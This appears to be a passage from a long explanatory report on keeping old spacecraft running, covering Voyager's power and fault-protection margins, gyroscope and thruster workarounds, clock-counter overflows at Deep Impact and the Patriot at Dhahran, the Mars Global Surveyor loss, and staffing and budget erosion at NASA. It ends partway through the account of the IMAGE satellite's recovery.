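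These are minimum figures, and the engineers hope for more. Badaruddin spoke of two years or longer. In *Voyager 1 at one light-day* (Al-Ahmed, 2026), project scientist Linda Spilker offered "three to five more years", while joking that her predecessor had given the same estimate in 2012. The cautious figures are better for planning because the 10-watt calculation treats power as the only limit, and a fuel line whose temperature nobody can measure may get too cold before the power runs out.

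### Wear, and how to work around it

A stepper motor turns the small platform that holds Voyager's charged-particle instrument, so the instrument can point in different directions. Engineers tested the motor to 500,000 steps before launch. According to NASA, it had taken more than 8.5 million steps, 17 times the tested number, by the time the team switched off the instrument on Voyager 2 in March 2025.

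A life test that ends without a failure gives only a minimum lifetime. After step 500,000, nobody could tell from the test whether the motor had a thousand steps left or 8 million, and the operators found out by continuing to use it. They could take that risk because a jammed motor would have blocked only part of one instrument's view, without harming the rest of the spacecraft. When they shut down the same instrument on Voyager 1 in April 2026, they left its motor turning, which uses half a watt, to have the best chance of reviving the instrument if they find spare power.

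Operators have more options when the worn part is a sensor, because software can sometimes calculate what the sensor used to measure. The European Space Agency did this with Mars Express, which has orbited Mars since 2003. The spacecraft uses star trackers to work out which way it is pointing, and between their pictures it relied on laser gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning. In 2017 engineers saw from changes in the lasers' brightness that four of the six gyroscopes were heading for failure. The software needed gyroscopes at all times, so they expected to lose the mission in the first half of 2019.

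The star trackers already held most of the missing information. If a spacecraft points in direction θ₁ at time t₁ and θ₂ at time t₂, its average rate of turn is

rate = (θ₂ − θ₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

The calculated rate is noisier than a gyroscope's measurement. If each measured direction has a typical random error σ, the error in the rate is √2 × σ ÷ (t₂ − t₁). With errors of 5 arcseconds and readings 10 seconds apart, that is about 0.7 arcseconds per second. Waiting longer between readings reduces the error, but the result is then older, and the spacecraft's rotation may have changed in the meantime.

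In April 2018 the engineers installed software that used this kind of estimate and left the gyroscopes off most of the time. If a gyroscope ages only while running and has 1,000 hours left, it would last six weeks in continuous use, but more than two years if it ran 5 per cent of the time. The agency expected the change to keep Mars Express operating into the mid-2020s.

The mission now depends more on its star trackers, which can fail to determine the spacecraft's orientation if sunlight enters them or the spacecraft turns too fast. Engineers therefore reduced the use of the gyroscopes instead of ending it.

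Working around failed parts can reduce a spacecraft's performance, as it has with the Hubble Space Telescope. In June 2024, when Hubble had only two dependable gyroscopes left, NASA began pointing it with one and kept the other in reserve. Other sensors supply the missing measurements. Hubble now takes longer to settle on a target, which reduces its observing efficiency by about 12 per cent, and it can no longer follow objects closer than Mars. Engineers had worked out the one-gyroscope method about two decades earlier, so they did not have to invent it after a failure.

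No calculation can do the work of a thruster. When one clogs, the operators need another that works.

### The thrusters that nobody expected to use again

Voyager 1's roll thrusters keep a guide star in view, which helps keep the antenna pointed at Earth. In 2004 two heater circuits in the main roll thrusters stopped working. These thrusters cannot fire safely when cold, so the team switched to a backup set and gave up on the originals. Badaruddin explains in Live Science's *'Yet another miracle save'* that the team had a perfectly good backup and probably did not expect the probe to last another 20 years.

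By early 2025, propellant residue was slowly blocking the backup thrusters. The large antenna in Canberra, the only one powerful enough to command the Voyagers, was due to close for an upgrade on 4 May and stay out of service until February 2026, apart from short returns in August and December. If the thrusters clogged completely during that time, the team might have been unable to respond.

An engineer then suggested that the heaters might never have broken, and that some disturbance might have caused the 2004 failure by flipping their switches. WBHM's *A broken thruster jeopardized Voyager 1, but engineers executed a remote fix* reports that controllers in 2004 had seen the heater switches turn off by themselves, and that the team reviewed the old records before deciding to try again.

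The attempt was risky because the team had to turn on the main thrusters before it could restore the heaters. If the probe drifted too far from its guide star in the meantime, it would automatically fire the cold thrusters, which could cause an explosion. The engineers sent the commands on 20 March 2025. About 46 hours later, data from the probe showed the heaters warming up.

The 2004 observation that the heaters were off was correct, but the explanation was wrong. The mistake did little harm at the time, and trying to correct it then might have been unwise. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that a switch was to blame, and a 1 per cent chance that trying to reset it would destroy the probe. With a healthy backup, success would have gained the team almost nothing. Now suppose the backup has a 50 per cent chance of clogging during the antenna closure. An attempt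 then has a 5 per cent chance of saving the mission and still has a 1 per cent chance of ending it. An attempt can therefore become worthwhile without any new evidence about the fault.

Operators of an old machine therefore have good reason to re-examine equipment they have written off whenever its replacement starts to fail. The original notes are more helpful if they separate what the controllers saw from what they concluded. We should not expect many revivals, though, because most equipment that stops responding probably is broken, and failed attempts to revive it rarely make the news.

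### How fault protection ages

Fault protection can go out of date even if nobody changes it. A threshold can stop suiting the spacecraft, and a response can rely on something the spacecraft no longer has, such as a working backup or a nonessential load to switch off. Voyager's rule for low power has both problems.

Suppose a spacecraft's power demand follows a normal distribution around the forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 watt, and fault protection acts if demand uses up the margin. With 5 watts of margin, the chance of this on any one occasion is about one in 3.5 million. With 2 watts, it is about one in 44. At Voyager's rate of decline, the margin would shrink from 5 watts to 2 in nine months if nobody reduced the load. Fault protection would then start to trigger on ordinary variations in demand, even though they were no larger than before.

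Voyager 1 came close to this on 27 February 2026, when its power fell unexpectedly during a planned roll. According to NASA, engineers knew that any further drop could trigger the undervoltage response, which would shut down components automatically and leave the team with a long, risky recovery. Seven weeks later, the team switched off the charged-particle instrument. It was already next on the agreed list, but the immediate purpose was to avoid triggering the undervoltage response.

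The same mechanism had already caused trouble in October 2024. According to NASA, the team commanded Voyager 1 on 16 October to turn on a heater, for which it should have had ample power. Fault protection responded by lowering the data rate, which changed the form of the radio signal. On 18 October the ground antennas didn't pick up the signal where engineers expected it, but the engineers located it later that day.

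On 19 October the signal seemed to vanish altogether. Engineers suspected that fault protection had acted twice more, shutting off the main transmitter and turning on a weaker one that Voyager 1 had not used to contact Earth since 1981. They weren't sure they could detect its signal from that distance, but the antennas picked it up. The main transmitter was back in use the next month.

In earlier years, fault protection would have switched off something unimportant. By 2024, as NASA later explained, the team had already turned off every non-essential system except the science instruments, so fault protection cut power to the main transmitter. The rule worked as intended, but the team's sensible power savings had gradually shut down the non-essential systems it relied on. An automatic response can also be fatal, as Mars Global Surveyor's safe mode was in 2006.

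The team also began using a safety reserve to run Voyager 2's instruments, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager Will Do More Science With New Power Strategy* (2023). The reserve was a small amount of generator power set aside for the voltage regulator's backup circuit, which protects the instruments from electrical fluctuations. The engineers argued that the electrical system had stayed fairly stable for more than 45 years, and that they could monitor the voltage and respond if it changed too much.

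Using the reserve was probably the right decision. The team expected it to keep a fifth instrument running for three more years, but it exposed all five to a surge. Suppose a surge would destroy all five, on average halfway through those three years. Running four instruments safely would give 12 instrument-years, while running five would give 15, or 7.5 if a surge happened. Using the reserve therefore gives more instrument-years on average unless the chance of a surge is above 40 per cent. That threshold would be lower if we also counted science after the three years, but JPL judged the risk to be small.

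JPL expected the change to postpone the next instrument shutdown until 2026, but the team had to switch one off in 2024 and could not use the same reserve again. With so little margin, a small error in the power forecast can move a shutdown date by a year or more.

### The signal losses of late 2026

On 18 and 19 October 2026, ground antennas twice failed to detect Voyager 1 at scheduled times. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. The team had finished the Big Bang work in September, and NASA JPL's account does not attribute the recovery to it, though Universe Today does.

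Engineers have established that one group of Voyager 1's thrusters went offline and its backups took over. Fault protection switches groups automatically when the onboard computers detect a problem with the active one. Badaruddin said the team had never seen the spacecraft do anything like it.

At the end of October, JPL had not explained why the thrusters went offline or why the signal disappeared. The antenna may have drifted away from Earth during the switch between thrusters and then come back, which would fit the signal returning without help. The signal may also have changed form, as it did in 2024. In either case, the response needed a second set of thrusters that still worked. Voyager 1 had one, but after nearly half a century both the original set and its backup can easily be worn.

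A different fault followed within four weeks. On 14 November the team found that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data, as NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports. Its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys the data, still arrives, which means the antenna points at Earth and the transmitter works. NASA suspects a fault in the computer that collects and formats the data, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, and is checking for a link with the October silence.

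The symptoms resemble those of a 2023 memory failure, which engineers eventually repaired from the ground. In *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone* (Gohd, 2026), Dodd said she was confident the data would return, but that the team expects more faults because of the probe's age and distance. On 25 November, Exame's *Voyager 1 chega a um dia-luz da Terra* (2026) reported that NASA had still not confirmed the cause. Engineers had been measuring the spacecraft's power margin in fractions of a watt, and they will have no temperature or voltage readings until the data return.

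## Clocks, counters and stored settings that outlive their assumptions

Power and moving parts usually decline slowly enough for operators to anticipate failures. Some software faults do no harm for months or years and then take effect without warning, even though nothing on board has worn out.

Engineers can be right to accept a known weakness that will not matter within the planned mission, as with the power circuits on NOAA-16 and NOAA-17. When managers extend the mission, somebody has to remember the weakness. Security weaknesses present at launch can also persist for years, according to *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026), which reports security findings in 92 of the 126 software repositories it examined. An attacker has to find those weaknesses before they do damage, whereas a clock fault can do damage once enough time has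 passed.

### When a counter runs out

A digital clock adds one to a stored number at every tick. A number stored in n bits can take 2^n values, so after 2^n ticks the counter overflows and usually starts again from zero:

time to overflow = 2^n × length of one tick

A 32-bit counter that ticks every tenth of a second overflows after 4,294,967,296 ticks. That takes about 429.5 million seconds, which is 4,971 days or 13.6 years.

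| Length of one tick | Time until a 32-bit counter overflows |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 49.7 days |
| 10 milliseconds | 497 days |
| 0.1 second | 13.6 years |
| 1 second | 136 years |

A counter that counts tenths of a second is more dangerous than one that counts milliseconds or seconds, because it outlasts any ground test and can then overflow during an extended mission. A millisecond counter will probably overflow during ground testing or early in the flight, while engineers are watching closely, and a seconds counter will outlast the machine.

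Overflow can be harmless. In *Stupid Software Errors*, Raftery (2015) questioned whether engineers should always try to eliminate it, using the example of a button press timed by a 16-bit counter that restarts after 65,536 milliseconds. If someone presses the button when the counter reads 65,530 and releases it after the restart, when it reads 10, the subtraction gives −65,520. In 16-bit arithmetic, that wraps round to the correct answer of 16 milliseconds.

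When a counter restarts, comparing times is more error-prone than subtracting them. Just after the restart, a deadline a few minutes away appears to be years away, and a record from the previous minute appears to come from the future. Software that treats an impossible date as a fault may then respond to a fault that doesn't exist.

Suppose the hypothetical Europa lander started a 32-bit count of tenths of a second when it landed. The counter would overflow about seven months after the lander's thirteenth anniversary. The earlier estimates of the lander's chance of failing in year fourteen, from 1 to 20 per cent, would omit this overflow, which would be the main danger and would happen on a predictable date. A spare computer running the same software from the same start would overflow at the same moment. The lander's thirteen good years would be no evidence about this risk, because the fault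 has no effect until the counter overflows.

### Deep Impact

NASA launched Deep Impact in January 2005 on a six-month mission to hit comet Tempel 1 with a projectile and study what came out. The main spacecraft flew past a second comet in 2010 and went on working as a space telescope. The team was in touch with it only about once a week, according to A'Hearn (2013) in *Mission Status Reports*. The team last made contact on 8 August 2013 and lost the spacecraft some time between 11 and 14 August.

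JPL's *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013) reported that controllers suspected a software fault had made the computers restart repeatedly, leaving them unable to fire the thrusters that kept the spacecraft steady. Its antennas could then be pointing anywhere, and its solar panels might have turned away from the Sun. Restarting would not clear the fault if the date was still past the limit each time the software started.

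JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) says that the exact cause of Deep Impact's loss is unknown, but that analysis had found "a potential problem with computer time tagging". Michael A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, was more definite. He told Clark (2013), in *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission*, that running the spacecraft for many years past its design lifetime had caused an overflow in the onboard time and a continuous cycle of rebooting. He told Vergano (2013), in *NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission*, that the fault-protection software would have misread anything after 11 August 2013. SAE Mobilus' *Methodology for Designing Fault-Protection Software* (2006) lists "timing gates" among that software's building blocks, so the software relied on timing.

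None of these statements gives the size of the counter or the length of its tick. The popular explanation, a 32-bit count of tenths of a second, began as a guess on Reddit that assumed the count started at midnight on 1 January 2000. Wallace (2013), in *Deep Impact*, passed the guess on to a mailing list for specialists in computer time.

Mission documents support the starting date. *Deep Impact Spacecraft Clock Correlation* (Carcich, 2006) records that the team set the spacecraft's clock to count seconds from noon on 1 January 2000, Universal Time. A 32-bit count of tenths of a second from the same moment would run out at about 12:39 on 11 August 2013. The clock lost about a second a day, which could delay the overflow by nearly an hour but would not change the date. A count that began at launch would have lasted until August 2018.

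The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If someone tried 20 combinations of starting date, tick and counter size, and each gave a random day in the eight and a half years of flight, the chance that any of them would hit the right day is about 0.6 per cent. Carcich (2011), in *Deep Impact/EPOXI Spacecraft Clock*, shows that the hardware clock counted whole seconds in 32 bits, which is enough for 136 years. The hardware clock was therefore not the problem, and any count of tenths must have been a separate one kept by software.

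An overflow in onboard time therefore very probably ended the mission, although the spacecraft never sent the data that would have confirmed it. The inference that the overflow occurred in a counter of tenths of a second is a good one, but it is not an official finding.

If this explanation is right, the counter had already used five of its 13.6 years before launch. The remaining 8.6 years were 17 times as long as the planned mission, so a reviewer in 2004 could reasonably have approved the counter. The team should have checked the limit again in 2011 and 2012, when it fired the engine to put the spacecraft on course for an asteroid in January 2020, more than six years after the last date its software could handle.

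The same mission had a smaller problem with another counter. The part of the clock that counted microseconds restarted after one million, although its 20 bits could hold slightly more. Carcich explains that some ground software assumed it used the full range. This put errors of up to about 40 milliseconds into the archived data until the team noticed.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

A clock can also go wrong without overflowing. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office audit for Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew as long as the computer stayed on.

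The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds. In binary, 0.1 goes on for ever, as one third does in decimal, so a computer with 24-bit registers had to cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, so its error was

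360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

The timing error matters because a Scud travels so fast. After detecting one, the radar predicts where it will be next and searches only the range gate, a small area around that point. GAO calculated how far the error moved the gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
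| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the gate would shift by about 575 metres after 100 hours. At either speed, the shift is far too large for the Patriot to track its target, because it loses the target once the gate has moved by half its width, which takes about 20 hours.

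GAO's account leaves a puzzle, which Skeel pointed out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since someone switched the computer on. If both times are too small by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels. Write ε for 2⁻²⁰, and t₁ and t₂ for the true times of the pulses:

(1 − ε)t₂ − (1 − ε)t₁ = (1 − ε)(t₂ − t₁)

For pulses a second apart, the error is about a millionth of a second, however long the computer has been running.

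Skeel's inquiries found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not put it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

t₂ − (1 − ε)t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

The extra term, εt₁, grows with running time and reaches 0.343 seconds after 100 hours. Skeel does not say who supplied this explanation, but it accounts for something that GAO's explanation does not. If this explanation is right, the rounding error became harmful only after someone partly corrected it.

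The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed put to defend airfields and ports. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so one line of arithmetic gives the limit:

8 hours × (50 ÷ 20) = 20 hours

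According to GAO, Army officials did not do this calculation and assumed that American crews were not running the system for that long. Their programmers finished a correction on 16 February. On 21 February, officials warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds. Crews would probably have done this if a warning had specified a number of hours. This might not have saved the soldiers, because a Patriot that tracked the Scud could still have missed it. Skeel notes serious doubts about how often Patriots hit Scuds.

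### Mars Global Surveyor

A fault in the spacecraft's stored settings ended the Mars Global Surveyor mission. Operators introduced it in the tenth year of flight, while trying to correct a difference too small to matter. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, reconstructs what happened.

The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, whose settings the team tried to keep identical. One setting was the angle for pointing the main antenna in contingency mode, the mission's name for safe mode, and operators had to update it from time to time. In September 2005 they updated the two systems on separate occasions and typed the angle with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team later found it in a full memory readout and decided to correct it.

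The correction sent in June 2006 had the wrong memory addresses, so it overwrote the settings for how far the solar arrays could turn and where the antenna pointed in safe mode. Gerard Holzmann, who led JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software, told ENGenious, a Caltech magazine, that the address was off by one word and that the two settings were next to each other in memory.

Neither setting had any effect for five months because the spacecraft did not need to use them. On 2 November 2006 operators sent a routine command to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun and control their temperature. With its limit gone, one array drove against its mechanical stop. Fault protection registered a jammed array and switched to the spare drive controller. At the start of a 13-minute contact, operators saw a long list of alarms, but the data also showed the array turning freely again and no sign of immediate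 danger. They called in the engineers they needed. Two hours later, at the next scheduled contact, the main receivers detected no signal.

In safe mode, the whole spacecraft had turned to get sunlight onto a solar array that its software treated as stuck. This exposed one of the two batteries to the Sun, and it overheated. Overcharging also heats a battery, so the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery early on every orbit. The other battery could not carry the full load alone, and both ran down. The board estimated that the spacecraft lost power 10 to 12 hours after the fault, and JPL's figure was 11 hours.

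The team might have been able to act in those hours if it had known what was happening, but the second wrong setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth. Radio-science equipment on the ground happened to record a faint signal, which engineers found the following week. NASA ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

Either wrong setting would have been less dangerous alone. If only the array limit had been wrong, safe mode would probably have pointed the antenna at Earth, and the team would have had several hours to notice the hot battery. The array would not have hit its stop that day if the antenna setting had been the only error. A single upload caused both errors, but an analyst who treated them as independent would have thought the combination very unlikely.

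Earlier successes with safe mode gave little protection against this. Some years earlier, project manager Tom Thorpe had told SpaceNews that the spacecraft had entered contingency mode four times in six months and that the team had restored communications each time. Those recoveries showed that safe mode worked when the settings were right and the arrays were where the software expected them.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures could not catch the error. It also blamed the design, because safe mode did not check that the spacecraft's position was thermally safe, and the spacecraft's data did not show ground controllers what had caused the first fault. Budgets and staff had shrunk during the extended missions. The board thought this could increase risk but found no direct evidence that it caused the loss.

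According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007), the board made ten key recommendations about procedures, spacecraft design and the savings that managers make late in long missions. JPL's announcement gives two that apply to other spacecraft:

- Review every non-routine change to stored data more thoroughly before sending it.
- Check whether a spacecraft could overheat in its safe modes.

The board said the team should have periodically reviewed whether the stored settings still suited the spacecraft's condition. It criticised the lack of any assessment of the risks from staff turnover, and found that the mission had not applied its best training methods to every operations job.

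A long mission gives operators more chances to make a serious error when changing stored settings. Suppose, for illustration, that a team sends 50 changes each year and one in a thousand contains a serious error that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such error is about 5 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent over ten years.

### Finding the fault before its trigger

In all three cases, the machine depended on a limit its operators had not stated. It kept working for a while after the fault was in place, and then an ordinary event exposed the fault.

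| Machine | Unstated limit | Delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Impact | The last date its software could handle | 8.6 years from launch | The arrival of that date |
| Patriot | About 20 hours of continuous running | About 80 hours past the limit | A fast missile |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Safe mode worked only with correct settings and a cool battery | 5 months from the bad upload | A routine solar-array command |

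The delay makes these faults hard to notice. Good health data in October 2006 showed that Mars Global Surveyor's working equipment was fine, but could not show whether its emergency settings were correct. Engineers therefore have to look for such faults deliberately.

The simplest check for Deep Impact would have been a search for time-dependent limits. In such a search, engineers list every counter, timer and stored date, with its size, tick length and starting point, then calculate when each one runs out and compare those dates with the end of the proposed extension. Nuclear operators do something similar when they re-examine time-limited analyses before running a plant for longer. Engineers could have found the Patriot's problem the same way if they had also looked for calculations that grow less accurate with time.

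Software tools can help with the search. In the exchange that Raftery joined, Daniel Kästner reported that an automatic analyser had taken six hours to prove that more than 700,000 lines of avionics code contained no arithmetic overflows. But any proof that a running counter will never overflow must assume how long the counter will run, and a proof that assumes five years does not cover year fourteen. A search for overflows alone would also have missed the Patriot's fault, which did not involve an overflow.

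The Mars Global Surveyor team needed to read back the spacecraft's memory after each upload and compare it with a master copy on the ground, updated with only the intended changes. A full comparison in June 2006 would have shown two settings that nobody had meant to alter, with five months left to restore them. Comparing the two onboard systems with each other is less reliable, because a wrong value sent to both will match. It can also raise false alarms, as it did over the difference in precision. The team could have recorded that difference and left it alone, since it had no effect and every correction carried some risk.

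The third check is to run the software on a ground copy of the machine with the clock set forward. Deep Impact's team had suitable equipment at JPL and at Ball Aerospace, the spacecraft's builder, and A'Hearn describes using it in 2010 to rehearse the second comet flyby. If the equipment reproduced the relevant software and clock, setting the date to 12 August 2013 would probably have triggered the rebooting on the ground. A good time for this test would have been before the team committed the spacecraft to a 2020 asteroid flyby.

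The same method works for the Patriot because its error depends on the clock's count. Testers who set the count to 3.6 million tenths of a second could immediately see the effect of running for 100 hours, provided they also simulated a moving target. Setting the count forward would not expose faults that build up through use, such as a memory that slowly fills. To find those, engineers need to run the system for a long time, as the Army did in an endurance test after Dhahran.

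Tests like these should be run on the ground copy. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes an uncrewed Starliner capsule whose mission timer was 11 hours ahead. The flight software fired the thrusters at the wrong time and used so much fuel that the capsule could not reach the International Space Station.

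## How knowledge, staffing and ground equipment erode

Rehearsing a fault on the ground requires a working copy of the spacecraft and people who understand it, and a long mission can lose both before anything fails in space. The organisation can drift from the original design assumptions faster than the spacecraft does. The spacecraft's hardware changes only through wear, while on Earth engineers retire, manufacturers stop supporting old computers, and network managers close or rebuild antennas for reasons unrelated to the mission.

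### What leaves with the people

Drawings record what the builders made but often leave out the design rationale, which is the reasoning behind their choices. It includes why a threshold has its present value, which alternative failed in testing, and which weaknesses the builders accepted because they expected the mission to end before those weaknesses mattered. Operators can run a spacecraft for years without this knowledge, but they need it when they want to change something. For example, someone who knows only that a heater must stay on cannot judge when it would be safe to turn it off.

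Ordinary turnover is enough to lose it. If 8 per cent of the hypothetical Europa lander's team leaves each year, the chance that any one of the original engineers is still there after thirteen years is

0.92^13 ≈ 0.34

If only two team members understood the power software, there is a 44 per cent chance that both have left. With four, the chance of losing them all falls to 19 per cent. If the team has replaced everyone who left, its headcount will not show the loss.

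This calculation assumes that people leave independently, but sometimes many leave together. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that about 4,000 NASA civil servants took a buyout in 2025. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) puts the year's loss at a fifth of the agency's staff. Both writers work for The Planetary Society, which campaigned against the cuts, and neither gives the number of those who left who had worked on old spacecraft. But buyouts probably appeal most to people near retirement, who are also the most likely to remember why an old spacecraft was designed as it was.

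An old mission can also be a good place to train replacements. The National Academies committee considered extended missions suitable for training students and early-career scientists because the data arrive predictably and the work is calmer than building a new spacecraft. Newcomers still need to overlap with someone who knows the design, or they will learn the routine procedures without the reasons for them.

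### Smaller budgets and longer silences

In 2016, extended missions made up most of NASA's science fleet but used only about 12 per cent of its science budget, partly because NASA had already paid to build and launch them. Operations budgets also usually fall substantially when a mission is extended. The National Academies committee thought these cuts were usually justified because teams become more efficient with practice. Opportunity's team rented cloud computing instead of maintaining its own machines, automated routine tasks, trained people to do one another's jobs and stopped appointing deputies. Deputies serve as backups, so cutting them is safe only if cross-training has prepared other people to fill in.

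After several years, most teams have made all the savings they safely can. Managers then tend to protect operations and take further cuts from the science until little of it is left. With 3 per cent inflation, a flat budget buys about a quarter less after ten years. Old equipment can also raise costs. A failed radio receiver on one of the Voyagers and the jammed main antenna on Galileo, a Jupiter orbiter, required expensive workarounds.

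One way to save money is to contact the spacecraft less often. This also eases the load on the shared antenna networks, which the committee said the number of spacecraft could strain. The price is that a fault can go unnoticed for longer. Mars Global Surveyor had about 11 hours of power left after its last fault. If such a fault happens at a random moment, the chance that a scheduled contact falls within those 11 hours is

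11 ÷ hours between contacts

The figure is 46 per cent with daily contacts and 7 per cent with weekly ones, like Deep Impact's. A contact might not save the spacecraft, but operators can't respond to a fault they haven't seen.

NASA's Earth Science Division accepts much less risk in extended missions than the other science divisions do, because its data serve national needs as well as research. The committee accepted this difference but warned that some of the people involved may not be aware of the risks. Mission teams told the committee that NASA sometimes seemed to assume it could keep cutting budgets without consequences. Those teams had an interest in larger budgets, and the committee did not measure how much any cut had raised the chance of losing a spacecraft. It also acknowledged that officials under budget pressure may have felt they had no choice. As an inexpensive remedy, it wanted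 headquarters, the managing centre and the project to discuss risk together at technical reviews and when preparing each proposal, so that all of them would know what risks they were accepting.

Several of its other recommendations have to start long before an extension:

- Design ground systems and procedures with a possible extension in mind, without letting it drive up the cost.
- Consider the later, smaller team when recruiting the first one, and cross-train people before the numbers fall.
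- Keep procedures simple from the start, because an extended mission rarely has the money to develop new ones.

The National Academies committee also wanted NASA to keep funding for a productive mission roughly level, allowing for inflation, after the mission's first two extension reviews. It said some reviewers should serve on consecutive panels so that each panel would know what the last one had heard. It found reviews every two years too burdensome and proposed one every three years, along with regular checks on the spacecraft's health. Congress changed the interval to three years in 2017.

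### Proposals to end missions outright

Recent White House budgets have proposed more drastic measures than gradual cuts. The request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, would have reduced NASA's science budget by 47 per cent. Kiraly reports that the request led to plans to terminate 19 missions already in flight. Congress rejected nearly all of the request in January 2026, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. It funded three missions that the request would have ended, with $10 million for the Pluto probe New Horizons, $27.2 million for Juno at Jupiter and $63 million for the Chandra X-ray telescope.

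The White House made much the same request again in April 2026. It named only a few of the missions it would end, so Dreier and colleagues compared the request line by line with earlier budgets. They found 53 missions that it probably left unfunded, nearly half of them in extended operation. Scientific American's *White House budget seeks to scrap 54 major NASA science missions* puts the count at 54, based on the same group's analysis, and lists Juno, New Horizons, Chandra, the Fermi gamma-ray telescope and the SOHO solar observatory among those at risk. NASA has not confirmed either list, and some missions may have moved to another budget line.

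Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, sets out the competing figures.

| Billions of dollars | All of NASA | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 24.4 | 7.25 |
| White House request for 2027 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| House committee, May 2026 | 24.4 | 6.0 |
| Senate subcommittee, November 2026 | 24.9 | 7.43 |

The Senate bill explicitly rejects ending any of the 53 missions, but Congress has not passed a full-year budget for 2027. Stopgap funding runs until 11 December 2026. Dreier wrote in The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) that the final decision would very likely fall to the new Congress, which meets in January.

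Ending extended missions would free less money than their number suggests. In 2016 the National Academies committee calculated that ending all of them would add only about 25 per cent to the budget for developing new missions. Some old spacecraft also support other missions. NASA's Mars orbiters relay data from the rovers, so switching off an orbiter could reduce the data received from a rover mission that is still funded.

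A proposal to end a mission can still damage it if Congress rejects the proposal, because engineers who expect a project to close have good reason to look for other work. In October 2026, *Space in the 2026 elections* (Kiraly, 2026) described NASA's science programme as running with fewer people and less research funding than Congress had intended. Congress also cannot replace what a satellite uses up in orbit. It gave the Earth satellite Terra $11.4 million for 2026 after the White House had proposed ending the mission, but on 17 November NASA announced that Terra would stop collecting science data (NASA, 2026). *NASA to end Terra satellite mission after 27 years of Earth observation* (WAM, 2026) reported that Terra had worked for almost 27 years, against a planned six, and that operators had already turned off some instruments to save power. They plan to use the remaining fuel to lower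 its orbit before shutting it down in January 2027.

### Two satellites on very little money

Another organization can occasionally take over a mission when NASA stops funding it. GALEX, an ultraviolet telescope launched in 2003 for a 29-month mission, was still working when NASA put it in standby in February 2012. Its science team wanted Caltech to run it with private money. A NASA official told Spaceflight Now that the agency could not accept outside funds to extend a mission. NASA and Caltech also had to settle who would be liable if the satellite hit something in orbit or on re-entry. NASA lent the satellite to Caltech under an agreement signed that May and remained its owner.

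The GALEX team raised just over $1 million for about a year of minimal operation, according to the National Academies. Universities and telescope consortia bought observing time, and part-time student operators kept costs down. The satellite worked, but there was no immediate money to study the results. After a year the team was exhausted and returned the satellite to NASA, which decommissioned it. The scientist in charge told the committee he would not recommend the arrangement to anyone else.

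SAMPEX, which studied energetic particles near Earth, was easier to keep running during its eight years without NASA operations funding. Students at Bowie State University operated it as part of their education, the Aerospace Corporation paid to receive the data, and a Goddard scientist won a NASA grant to process them. The university had been operating SAMPEX since 1997, seven years before NASA's support ended, so no one had to find and train a new team quickly.

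That overlap probably explains much of the difference, though the satellites also had different instruments and users with different needs. The committee thought GALEX's transfer might have gone better with more notice and partial funding. It did not think NASA should rely on the kind of luck SAMPEX had when planning missions, since a company, a university and a grant panel all had to keep agreeing.

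### Rebuilding the ground system for IMAGE

NASA's IMAGE satellite shows how much work it takes to recover a mission after its team has disbanded. It launched in 2000 to study Earth's magnetosphere, completed its two-year mission, and went silent in December 2005. Engineers hoped that a long eclipse in 2007 would drain its power and make it restart, but it stayed silent, and NASA declared the mission over.

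On 20 January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in British Columbia, picked up IMAGE's signal while scanning the sky from home. According to NASA's *A Detailed Timeline of The IMAGE Mission Recovery*, another astronomer then found the signal in his recordings from October 2016. IMAGE had been transmitting for at least 15 months before anyone recognised its signal.

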